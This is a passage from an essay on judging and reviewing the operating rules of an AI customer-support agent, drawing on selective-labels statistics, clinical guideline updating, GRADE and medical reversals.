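Because assignment was random, the strict officers' results show that at least 28 of the system's 50 borrowers would repay, and the lenient officers' results show that at least 10 would default. The number of defaults is therefore between 10 and 22. The lenient officers' results alone would give a range of 10 to 25.

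*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision makers in another way, called contraction. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 while the strict one releases 80. Outcomes are on record for all of the lenient judge's 90, so the analyst has a model choose the 10 it rates riskiest to exclude. If 15 of the 90 missed court and six of them are among the model's 10, nine of the remaining 80 missed court. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court, the model made better choices at the same release rate.

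Contraction works even if judges rely on facts that never enter the file, but it can't assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also requires judges to see similar cases. In New York City, judges are assigned to bail cases almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025) to correct for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Their algorithms removed the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately.

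The company could use the method if some staff approve refunds more readily than others and callers reach them at random. It could then test a stricter refund rule on the calls that the most generous staff approved.

### Other cases missing from the log

A refusal, like detention, prevents anyone from observing what would have happened otherwise. If a rule forbids refunds more than 30 days after payment, the log will never contain the outcome of a refund made on day 31.

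Complaint counts miss customers who leave without complaining. A company that judges its rules by that count could make the count look better by removing the agent's explanation of how to complain. Sales records in the simulated wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues built similarly omit walk-in shoppers who found an empty shelf, so a buyer who orders too little sees low sales that seem to justify the small orders.

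An agent can also create the gap in its own memory by saving lessons only from successful calls. Suppose it apologized in 80% of the successful calls and 80% of the failed ones. If it saved only the successes, it may write a rule to apologize more. The hindsight formula for credit would give the apology no credit, but it requires the rate of apologies across all calls, which the agent can't calculate from successes alone. Developers make the same mistake when they study only the best of several self-edited agents.

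### Rules that look unnecessary because they work

Some rules prevent the harm they target, which leaves no record of why they were needed. Hospital models that predict which patients will deteriorate have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes one that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and some of the patients never develop low blood pressure.

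Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and treatment protects 25 of the 40 who would have developed the condition. Only 15 develop it, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by 25 points, even though 40% was the correct risk without treatment. If doctors then lose trust in the model and stop acting on its warnings, 25 more patients in the next similar group would develop the condition.

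Retraining on the new records would build the error into the next model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that the original predictions came from data collected before anyone acted on the model's warnings. Scotland's health service has met this problem with a model that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital stay. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the model's fourth version. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and may have acted on them. If they kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the newer records make those patients look safer than they would be without the extra care.

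Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after doctors start using it and still harm patients. Suppose the support agent has a rule against offering refunds to callers with two late payments, on the grounds that they will leave whatever happens. Only 30% of them stay, which seems to confirm the rule, but the log doesn't show that 50% would have stayed with refunds. The paper also finds that a model may be helping patients even as it becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk ones, because successful treatment makes the two groups' outcomes more alike.

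Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor test of a rule that changes what the agent does. For example, a rule might require the agent to check a caller's identity before changing the account that receives payments. After a year without fraud, an editor trying to shorten the rule book might delete the rule, but the log would contain no fraud whether the check had stopped fifty impostors or none.

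The calls that the check stopped provide better evidence. If the software logs each failed check, staff can investigate a random sample and count how many callers were impostors and how many were customers who had forgotten a password. This takes some staff time but doesn't require letting any fraud through. The count misses impostors whom the check deterred from calling, so it is more likely to understate the rule's value than overstate it.

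### The hot stove effect

An agent can also lose evidence when its rules make it give up on something too early. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They suggest that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will end up avoiding risk and resisting change. This could explain why some organizations behave this way, which people usually attribute to natural timidity.

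This happens because the agent corrects overestimates more often than underestimates. Suppose a new offer retains 50% of callers on average, but eight of the first ten stay. The agent keeps using it, and if 100 of the next 200 callers stay, the estimate falls from 80% to 51%. If only three of the first ten had stayed, the agent would have dropped the offer and the estimate would have remained at 30%.

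This can make good options look bad on average. Suppose the company's standard offer retains 60% of callers, and the company tries 100 new offers that would each retain 64%. It tests each one on ten callers and drops it for good if five or fewer stay. By the binomial distribution, each new offer has a 27% chance of being dropped.

| | Offers | Average estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped after ten callers | 27 | 45% |
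| Kept and used many more times | 73 | 64% |
| All | 100 | 59% |

Every new offer is better than the standard one, and every recorded result is correct, but the average estimate is slightly below 60%. A manager who read the file would conclude that new offers aren't worth trying.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) gives examples from outside business rules. Researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, because someone who doesn't trust a stranger never finds out whether the stranger was honest. The effect also occurs in online reviews, where shoppers avoid a poorly reviewed product and so few of them write the better reviews that would correct its score.

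An agent that writes its own lessons is especially vulnerable to this problem. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the models could still see the full log when they read a lesson from an unlucky failure. A working rule book may keep only the lesson, such as "don't offer the cheaper plan", and an agent that obeys it will never produce a case that contradicts it.

Giving each failed offer a second trial on ten new callers reduces the chance of wrongly dropping an offer that retains 64% of callers from 27% to about 7%. It also makes the company more likely to keep a bad offer. One that retains only 50% would pass at least one of the two trials 61% of the time, compared with 38% for a single trial. That error is easier to tolerate, because the company will discover it as it keeps using the offer. Until then, the company loses ten more customers per 100 calls than it would with the standard offer. If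 the outcome takes six months to observe, the second trial also adds six months.

### What it costs to recover the evidence

If the missing outcomes exist somewhere, the easiest remedy is to look up a random sample of them. Checking 100 of the 300 callers whom the agent handed over would give an estimate of retention among all 1,000 callers to within about 2.3 points either way, whereas the original bounds were 30 points apart. The sample has to be random because, if staff look up only the accounts that are easy to find, the customers they miss may be mostly those who left.

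Some accounts in a random sample will still be untraceable, but the company can calculate bounds on the overall figure. Suppose it traces 90 of the 100 and finds that 33 stayed. Each sampled caller represents three of the 300. If none of the ten untraced callers stayed, the overall figure is (490 + 3 × 33) / 1,000, or 58.9%. If all of them did, it is 61.9%. This range does not include sampling error.

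Outcomes that never happened require a different remedy, which is to let a small random share of cases bypass the rule. Of the callers who qualify for a handover to staff, the software could keep a random 5%, or 15 a month, with the agent. A year of this would yield 180 callers, probably enough to detect a ten-point difference between the agent and the staff in six-month outcomes. If the agent retained 27% of these callers and the staff would have retained 37%, the company would lose about 18 customers because of the test.

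The bypass can be larger at first and shrink later. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) derives the best policy for a decision maker who sees outcomes only for accepted cases. In the simplest version, where all cases look alike, the policy accepts cases above a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Accepting riskier cases early is worthwhile because their outcomes can improve every later decision.

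A bypass is unacceptable when one failure could seriously hurt someone, as with a rule that sends callers who mention suicide to trained staff. Bypasses are also a weak test of rules that guard against rare harms. If skipping the identity check leads to fraud in one call in 1,000, there is an 84% chance that a year of 180 bypassed calls would contain no fraud, which would make the check look useless.

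Where a bypass is impossible, expert judgement can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail with this kind of data, and proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If several staff members independently say that the agent should never handle calls about a stolen card, the company can treat those calls as failures without letting the agent try any. A mistake shared by all the experts would enter the data as a fact, so the company should label these outcomes as judgements and keep them separate from the observed ones.

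The company doesn't have to recover every missing outcome. If it would make the same decision about the handover rule whether retention is 58.9% or 61.9%, tracing the last ten callers would waste money.

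## Deciding when a rule is due for review: the practice of clinical guidelines

Waiting six months for outcomes and tracing the missing ones is too much work to do continuously for every rule, so the company has to decide which rules to reopen and when. Organizations that write clinical guidelines, which are sets of recommendations for how doctors should treat a condition, have studied the same problem for more than twenty years.

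### How guidelines are made

A panel of clinicians, researchers and patients first agrees on the questions the guideline will answer. Each question specifies a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes that matter. Researchers search for relevant studies, judge their quality and combine the results. The panel then weighs benefits against harms and drafts a recommendation. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has more than 350 guidelines and gives outside organizations four or six weeks to comment on a draft, according to *Ensuring that guideline recommendations are current and accurate*, a consultation version of a chapter in its manual.

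*Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how a recommendation changes. In 2004, NICE advised doctors to tell certain women having in vitro fertilization that either of two hormones would improve pregnancy rates. In 2013, it told doctors to offer progesterone, explaining that new evidence had shown that only progesterone was useful.

A recommendation like this is much like an operating rule. It has to work for patients who differ from one another, and its results arrive late and depend partly on luck. A doctor can't reread the trials before each appointment, just as a support agent can't recalculate retention before offering a refund.

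### How quickly recommendations age

The first estimate came from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), which checked 17 guidelines from a US government agency. The researchers surveyed members of the original panels and searched for new studies. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the evidence on one was inconclusive. About half the guidelines were out of date within 5.8 years, and the researchers advised checking every three years. The agency's summary, AHRQ (2002), lists heart failure and unstable angina among the seven to withdraw, and pressure ulcers and cardiac rehabilitation among the three to keep.

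In that study, a guideline needed a major update if even one key recommendation was outdated, so individual recommendations may last longer than whole guidelines. Another team followed 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. The share still valid was 92% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four.

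If a rule book of 50 rules aged at the same rate, about four would be out of date after a year. If the rules aged independently, the chance that all 50 were still valid would be 0.92⁵⁰, or 1.5%. The company therefore gains little by asking whether the whole rule book is current, and should ask about each rule separately.

Finding the outdated recommendations took a lot of reading. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that searches for all 249 recommendations in the four guidelines returned 39,136 references. Of these, 69 could justify an update to a recommendation in the sample, and they affected 25 of the 113 sampled recommendations. The yield was somewhat better than those totals suggest, because the references were counted for all 249 recommendations and the decisive ones only for the sample. The whole exercise still took 43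 people 1,171 hours.

In most cases, the changes that made a recommendation "out of date" were fairly minor. New evidence changed the direction of only one recommendation, on drugs for depression. Two-thirds of the decisive references changed the quality of the supporting evidence. The clinical experts and the methods specialist often disagreed about which references were decisive and settled their differences in meetings, so another group might have arrived at different percentages.

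Martínez García and colleagues compared nine updated NICE guidelines with their original versions, which were typically about seven years older. Of the 1,106 original recommendations, NICE had left 783 in place without formally reviewing the evidence. It had deleted 124 and had slightly amended 94 without reviewing the evidence for them. It had replaced 78 after an evidence review and kept 27.

NICE probably reviewed the areas where it expected change, so the replacement of 78 of those 105 reviewed recommendations may overstate how quickly recommendations age in general. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody knows how many of the 783 would have failed a review. A company that reviews only the rules people complain about will know just as little about the state of the rest.

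### Fixed dates and triggers

The simplest policy is to review everything at a fixed interval. In *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) pointed out that this wastes effort in fields that change slowly and comes too late in those that change quickly. By 2014 NICE had suspended its routine three-year reviews and was trying checks every two years, alternating between quick and full ones.

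Organizations can instead wait for an event that casts doubt on a recommendation. Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 7*, examined the published procedures of 133 organizations. The most common trigger for an update was a change in evidence (75%), while only 12% set a time when a guideline expires. NICE also watches for changes in law or medical practice, new guidance that contradicts its own, and drug safety alerts. It sorts these events by urgency and always puts safety first.

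Evidence is only part of what can make a rule obsolete. Shekelle and colleagues proposed six situations that call for an update:

- new evidence on a treatment's benefits and harms
- a change in which outcomes people consider important
- new treatments
- evidence that current practice is already as good as it can be
- a change in how much people value each outcome
- a change in the resources available

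Four of these can occur without any new study of the existing treatment. If the company launches a cheaper plan, for example, the refund rule might still work as well as before but no longer be the best offer.

Triggers depend on someone noticing them, so a review date is still useful as a backstop. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, in *Updating* (2024), advises giving each recommendation its own triggers and review date. The interval depends on how quickly the evidence is changing.

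| State of the evidence | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, or little new research | How to deliver care | Every 5–10 years |
| Building or changing | Disinfecting drinking water | Every 3–5 years |
| Uncertain, with rapid publication | COVID-19 treatments | As evidence appears, or at least yearly |

A review doesn't have to end in a change. NICE may update a recommendation, improve its wording without altering the intent, withdraw it, or keep it with a statement that it is current. NHMRC asks panels to record when they last reviewed the evidence, even if they changed nothing. Without that date, readers can't tell whether an unchanged rule was recently confirmed or forgotten.

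### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, a panel updates individual recommendations as evidence appears, instead of waiting to revise the whole document. The approach spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Best practices for guideline development in Critical Care*, the evidence was changing at unprecedented speed, and doctors and policymakers struggled to tell which studies to trust.

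The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) sets a working standard of searching for new evidence every three months and considering and publishing updates every six. A recommendation qualifies for this schedule if it matters a great deal for decisions, new evidence is likely to change it, and such evidence is on its way. The last condition rules out important questions that no one is studying, because frequent searches would find nothing new.

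Few recommendations pass in practice. Loveys, Babl and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline*, asked 25 experts to rank 38 recommendations on treating a common lung infection in infants. After two rounds of voting, at least 75% of the experts agreed to make four recommendations living, including the targets for blood oxygen, and to leave out 27. They reached no agreement on the other seven. The guideline's budget allowed for only four to six living recommendations, and voting was due to stop once four had passed, so the number chosen reflects the budget as well as need.

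*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 COVID-19 guidelines lasted between March 2020 and August 2022, while staff searched for new evidence every week.

| Type of recommendation | Median life in days |
|---|---|
| Drug treatments | 335 |
| Other treatments | 775 |
| Diagnosis | 368 |
| Organization of services | 739 |
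| All | 739 |

Two years is a surprisingly long time for advice written during a pandemic to last. One reason is that 91% of the recommendations rested on the committee's consensus, with no studies cited, so new trials had less to overturn. McFarlane and colleagues also counted withdrawals as updates, and many recommendations on services ended that way, so the overall median partly reflects when NICE closed its guidelines. The figure for drugs is probably a better guide to how fast rules go out of date when research is moving quickly.

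NICE published its updates an average of 29 days after the first trigger. By comparison, *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026) reports a median lag of two years after some pivotal trials in heart medicine.

### Whether living reviews stay alive

Other groups have found that pace hard to sustain. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 living reviews of the kind that guideline panels rely on, published by Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical research. By June 2023, 13 of the reviews had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. Six had a fixed schedule of updates every four to six months, but only one of these was updated on schedule.

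This neglect left many trials out of the reviews. De Silva and colleagues found 119 potentially eligible trials missing from the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially living, slightly more than the 118 already included. About 40% of the missing trials appeared while a finished review was waiting for publication. After October 2021, no version was published within three months of submission.

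The six authors they interviewed described funding running out and colleagues returning to their normal jobs. Some believed their conclusions were still correct but had no way to tell readers. The panel behind *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* also lacked the sustained funding to adopt a living approach, which it thought would need special software and a dedicated team.

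A company that promises to review all its rules every month is likely to end up in the same position. It would do better to watch a handful closely and check the rest once a year. By the consortium's criteria, the refund rule should be watched closely, because it affects many callers, its benefit is uncertain, and a test will produce new evidence. The rule "Ask the customer to confirm before changing a booking" is just as important, but it can be checked yearly because nobody expects a result that would overturn it.

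### A review schedule for the refund rule

Suppose the company starts testing a new version of the refund rule on 1 January, randomly assigning callers to the old or new wording. The first six-month outcomes arrive on 1 July, but they cover only the 33 or so people who called on 1 January. A month later, outcomes are available for about 500 callers per version, still few enough for chance to produce a difference of six points. The test needs 2,300 callers per version to detect a four-point gain. The last of them call around 19 May and reach six months around 19 November, so a sensible review date is 1 December.

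The schedule can be a short entry next to the rule:

| Entry | Refund rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer retention, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Keep callers who would otherwise leave over price |
| Expected effect | Four more callers in every 100 still customers after six months |
| Depends on | The rule to ask first why the caller is leaving |
| Early safety check | 1 March, using January's callers, to stop the new version if first-month departures have doubled |
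| Full review | 1 December |
| Last review and result | None yet |

The owner needs working hours set aside to review the rule, because assigning a name and a date wasn't enough to keep most of the Cochrane reviews current. The deputy takes over if the owner changes jobs during the eleven-month wait.

Some events should bring the review forward, such as a new law on cancellations, a cheaper plan, a cut in the refund budget or a large price cut by a rival. So should a new model behind the agent, since it may interpret "at its discretion" differently, and any edit to the rule about asking callers why they are leaving. A single refunded customer cancelling should not, since 40% of all callers leave within six months anyway.

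An event should lead to a check within days, though the rule may well stay unchanged. If the company replaces the model in March, for instance, both groups of callers get the new model at once, so the comparison between the two wordings is still fair. The owner can let the test continue, note the date of the change, and use it in the December analysis to look for a difference between earlier and later callers.

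People are most likely to leave out the entries for purpose and expected effect. Martínez García and colleagues found an explanation for only 81 of the 296 recommendations that NICE had amended, replaced or deleted. An editor who doesn't know why a rule exists can only guess whether its reason still holds. Guessing is especially risky for protective rules such as the identity check.

The company also has to decide what happens if the owner misses the review date. NHMRC withdraws its approval from publications that nobody has reviewed and reissued within five years. An overdue refund rule could revert to the old wording at little risk. But if the identity check expired because of a missed review, impostors could get into customers' accounts. An overdue protective rule should stay in force while a reminder goes to the owner's manager.

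Rules that apply to few cases need a different kind of review date. The refund rule for business accounts, for example, comes up too rarely for the same test, so its owner can review it once a year by checking whether its purpose still applies and whether results from similar rules have cast doubt on it.

### Where the comparison fails

Guideline panels mostly review trials that other people have run. Researchers elsewhere may have been testing the treatment, so a panel learns something even when a thorough search finds nothing new. But nobody outside the company is testing its refund rule. If a year passes without new evidence, the most likely reason is that the company didn't run a test, so it has to schedule the test as well as the review.

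The company does have a detailed record of its own cases, a kind of evidence that guideline panels seldom use in this way. Some are starting to. NICE may consider data on how widely doctors follow its recommendations, and the project behind Australia's living stroke guidelines aims to create a "closed-loop evidence system" that combines global research with local data, according to its STARDIT entry. But local records are prone to confounding and missing outcomes, which randomized trials are meant to avoid. A large number of new cases may therefore justify reviewing a rule without providing good enough evidence to decide whether to change it.

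Doctors can also notice that a guideline is out of date. Reddy and colleagues describe physicians facing difficult choices when new studies conflict with published advice. An agent that sees only the current call and its rule book has no such warning, so it will apply an outdated refund rule to every caller until someone changes it.

The biggest difference is speed. An agent that edits its own rules can do so every night, and the model may change several times before one test is complete. NICE's 29-day delay was short compared with a median life of 739 days, but the same delay would last nearly the whole life of a rule that changes monthly.

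Guideline organizations also avoid frequent changes because doctors find them hard to put into practice. An agent has less trouble, since it can read the new wording on its next call. But if the company changes a rule often, each version governs too few calls for the company to judge how well it works.

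## Deciding how much evidence a change needs: lessons from medical reversals

Setting a review date for the refund rule doesn't settle what the company should do with the results. Suppose the test ends with 62% of callers staying under the new wording and 60% under the old one. With 2,300 callers per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five. An editor who insists on statistical significance would keep the old wording, while one who goes with the better number would switch. How sure the company is about the effect and what it should do about it are separate questions, and guideline panels have a method for answering them separately.

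### Certainty and strength in GRADE

The method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Under the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a panel rates its certainty in the estimated effect on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists five concerns that lower the rating, and all of them could arise in a test of the refund rule.

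| Concern | How it could affect the refund test |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Staff moved some callers from one version to the other |
| Inconsistency | Refunds helped on one product line but not on another |
| Indirectness | The test measured one-month retention instead of six-month retention |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes both a loss and a gain |
| Publication bias | Teams reported only the tests that succeeded |

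According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, each concern can lower the rating by one or two levels, and two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Three findings can raise the rating: a very large effect, a bigger effect from a bigger dose, and confounding that should have hidden the effect but didn't. For example, if the agent gives refunds mainly to angry callers and they still remain customers longer than other callers, anger can't explain the result.

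The panel then makes its recommendation either strong or weak (also called conditional). *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for treatments whose benefits clearly outweigh their harms, and normally requires high or moderate certainty. But high certainty doesn't always lead to a strong recommendation. In one type of advanced lung cancer, randomized trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average. Schünemann and colleagues think a panel might still make only a weak recommendation for adding chemotherapy, because it is hard on patients and some would rather not have it.

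A strong recommendation can also rest on weak evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes five situations that justify doing this. In one example, the Endocrine Society advised against testosterone for men with prostate cancer because low-certainty evidence suggested it helps the cancer spread. In all five situations, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

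In the refund test, certainty starts at high and probably drops to moderate because the estimate is imprecise. Guyatt and colleagues also advise choosing the smallest difference that matters to patients. If the extra refunds cost as much as one point of retention is worth, retention must rise by more than one point for the company to benefit.

A doctor can treat a weak recommendation as a reason to discuss the options with the patient, but an agent is likely to apply weakly and well-supported rules to every caller in the same way. The company therefore has to express its doubt another way, such as by setting an earlier review date.

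### How thin the support often is

Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined 76 heart guidelines that European and American societies published between 2013 and 2024. These societies grade evidence on their own scale, where level A means several randomized trials or one large one, level B means a single trial or observational studies, and level C means expert opinion.

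Only 14.1% of the recommendations had level A support and 46.0% had level C, yet 48.9% were strong. At least 71% of the strong recommendations therefore lacked level A support, even if every level A recommendation was strong. The proportions barely changed in 12 years.

These figures show that a firmly worded recommendation may have little evidence behind it, and the same is probably true of most operating rules, which somebody wrote because they seemed sensible. The figures don't show how many recommendations are wrong, since expert opinion can be correct and some steps in a patient's care may be too obvious for anyone to test.

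### What trials of established practices find

A reversal is the withdrawal of an established practice after better evidence shows that it doesn't help or does harm. A famous example involves the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for others in 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

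They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice and set aside 1,373 that tested new practices. In 415 of the remaining 1,644, an established practice did no better than an older or lesser form of care. They then looked for systematic reviews of each practice and removed 19 cases that a review contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

Reversals made up 24% of the trials of established practices, but that share can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt and editors at three leading journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if even a minority of doctors used it outside trials. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals (53%). The rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

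Some of the trials didn't find a benefit but didn't rule one out either. In a trial of yearly breast screening for women in their forties, the screened group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list this as a reversal, although the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Their case against compression stockings after a stroke is much clearer. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. The stockings also caused problems, with adverse events in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of the others.

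Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 129 topics on which a society had published at least two versions of a guideline, and found 11 recommendations that a later version contradicted. They excluded cases in which the society replaced the old advice with something new, so the count understates how often advice changed. The table shows the evidence behind five of the 11.

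| Original advice | Evidence for it | Evidence for the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Consider pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis | One randomized trial | Nine randomized trials and two meta-analyses |
| Use isosorbide mononitrate to prevent bleeding from swollen veins when standard treatments are unsuitable | Two randomized trials | One randomized trial |
| Start thiopurine drugs early in some patients with Crohn's disease | Two randomized trials | One randomized trial |
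| Give antibiotics before endoscopy to patients with a recent vascular graft | Two animal studies | One narrative review |
| Consider a pulmonary artery catheter to guide fluid treatment in acute liver failure | None | None |

At least four of the 11 original recommendations cited randomized trials, so passing a test doesn't make a rule permanently safe. The advice on isosorbide mononitrate rested on two trials that found no significant difference between it and propranolol, a standard drug. The panel took this as support for using isosorbide mononitrate, but a later trial suggested that it was no better than a placebo at preventing bleeding or death. A company could make the same mistake by treating a new refund rule as equivalent to the old one because a small test found no difference.

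The amount of evidence panels needed for a reversal varied widely. One small trial with a wide confidence interval was enough to overturn the thiopurine advice, partly because patients on the drug had more adverse events. A panel that finds harm and no clear benefit has good reason to act sooner.

### The pneumonia antibiotic target

Panels usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. A well-documented example is a target for how quickly US hospitals should give antibiotics to patients with pneumonia.

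In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the government agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, shortened the target for giving antibiotics from eight hours after arrival to four. Hospitals' scores were public. The change had some support, although NEJM Clinician called it inexplicable. Houck, Bratzler and colleagues (2004), in *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients*, examined the records of 13,771 patients over 65 who had not taken antibiotics before arriving. Of those who received them within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the others. If the timing caused the whole difference, treating 91 patients within four hours instead of later would prevent one death within 30 days.

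These data were observational, so confounding was a serious risk. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes that patients with unusual symptoms tend to wait longer for antibiotics, and these patients may be more likely to die for other reasons. Miller (2006), in *Antibiotic Timing in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, notes that earlier Medicare studies had found higher mortality among patients who received antibiotics within two hours. The most likely explanation is that doctors treat the sickest patients first. No randomized trial had shown that a faster first dose saves lives.

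Doctors soon complained that the target pushed them to give antibiotics before they knew what was wrong. Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, tested this at one Baltimore hospital by comparing 255 pneumonia admissions from before the change with 293 from after it. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a national survey of emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms.

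| | Baltimore hospital | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 548 admissions | 13,042 visits |
| Measure | Share of pneumonia diagnoses that met set criteria at admission | Share of visits that ended in a pneumonia diagnosis |
| Before the four-hour target | 45.9% | 10% |
| After | 33.8% | 11% |
| Smallest change it could reliably detect | About 12 points | At least 1.5 points |

The last row is a rough calculation for 80% power. For the national survey, it assumes visits were spread evenly over the five years and ignores similarities among patients at the same hospital, which would make small changes harder to detect.

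Both results could be right, even though they look contradictory. Pneumonia admissions at the Baltimore hospital rose by 15% between the two periods. A 15% rise nationally would have taken the rate of diagnosis from 10% to 11.5%, which the survey could easily have missed. The survey also included no information on whether diagnoses were correct. If doctors diagnosed pneumonia in more patients who didn't have it and missed it in an equal number who did, the total would have stayed the same.

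The Baltimore study has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison, and one hospital may not represent the rest. It could reliably detect only a very large effect, so the 12-point drop may be an overestimate. The average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158, and was already well under four hours. At this hospital, the target may have made diagnosis less accurate without making treatment much faster.

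*CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008) mentions a 2007 study that linked heavy antibiotic use under the target to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at a small rural hospital. But in the national survey, patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor at the highest-scoring hospitals, compared with 66 minutes at the lowest-scoring ones. Patients with other problems also waited less at the highest-scoring hospitals, so a high score partly reflected a better-run department.

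The revisers acted before either study came out. From 2005, hospitals could exclude patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. In April 2007, the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, replaced the four-hour limit with a six-hour one. According to *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008), the Forum wanted to address unintended consequences and match new professional guidelines. The four-hour measure stayed in use until the end of 2008 because the government could retire it only through its annual payment rules.

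Few people were satisfied with the compromise. McCue, one of the Baltimore researchers, told O'Reilly that six hours was "a weak attempt at saving face". Bratzler, who had worked on the original mortality study, thought one hospital's results were not evidence of a general problem. The national study concluded that its data did not support the change. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department. *Quality Reporting Center's IQR Program Rule History* lists the removal of the six-hour measure in the rules for fiscal year 2012.

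Relaxing the target was reasonable given the evidence available. The case for four hours was weak, so even weak evidence of harm could outweigh it. A six-hour limit still discouraged the waits of up to ten hours that had prompted the measure. But nobody had shown that six hours was better than four or eight. If the agencies had first introduced the four-hour target at randomly chosen hospitals, they could have compared deaths and wrong diagnoses there with those at other hospitals within a year or two.

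### Setting a threshold for each rule

The company can work out how sure it needs to be from the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that a change is an improvement, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. The change is worth making if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a new refund wording would either gain or lose 40 customers a month. If it works, the company will use it for three years and gain 1,440 customers. If it doesn't, the company will learn this from a follow-up test after a year and restore the old wording, having lost 480. The threshold is 480 / (480 + 1,440), or 25%. If the company had committed to the new wording for three years, the possible loss would also be 1,440 and the threshold would rise to 50%.

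The threshold is as low as 25% only because a test will catch a mistaken change. The company can run that test from the start by keeping half the callers on the old wording, so the low threshold does not justify adopting an untested wording for everyone.

At the December review, the new wording leads by two points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the company had no expectations beforehand, there is about a 92% chance that the new wording is better. If such changes typically have true effects of about one point, the chance is about 78%. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the company should switch even though the difference isn't statistically significant, provided the gain is likely to cover the cost of the extra refunds.

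The answer changes if the old wording has strong evidence of its own. Suppose it had beaten the same alternative by five points in an earlier test of the same size. Averaging the two tests puts the old wording 1.5 points ahead, and the chance that the new one is better falls to between 7 and 15%, depending on the same assumption. The company should then keep the old wording, unless something has since made the earlier test irrelevant.

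Removing a safeguard requires much more certainty. Suppose dropping the identity check would save $1,000 a month in staff and computing time, but the check may be preventing one $20,000 fraud a month. If it is, removing it would lose the company a net $19,000 a month, so the company would need to be 95% sure that the check is useless.

| Change | If it turns out to be wrong | Reasonable standard |
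|---|---|---|
| Correct a billing date | Someone restores the old line | A check against the billing records |
| Reword an untested refund rule | Some customers leave before the company notices | Better results in a randomized test, even if not statistically significant |
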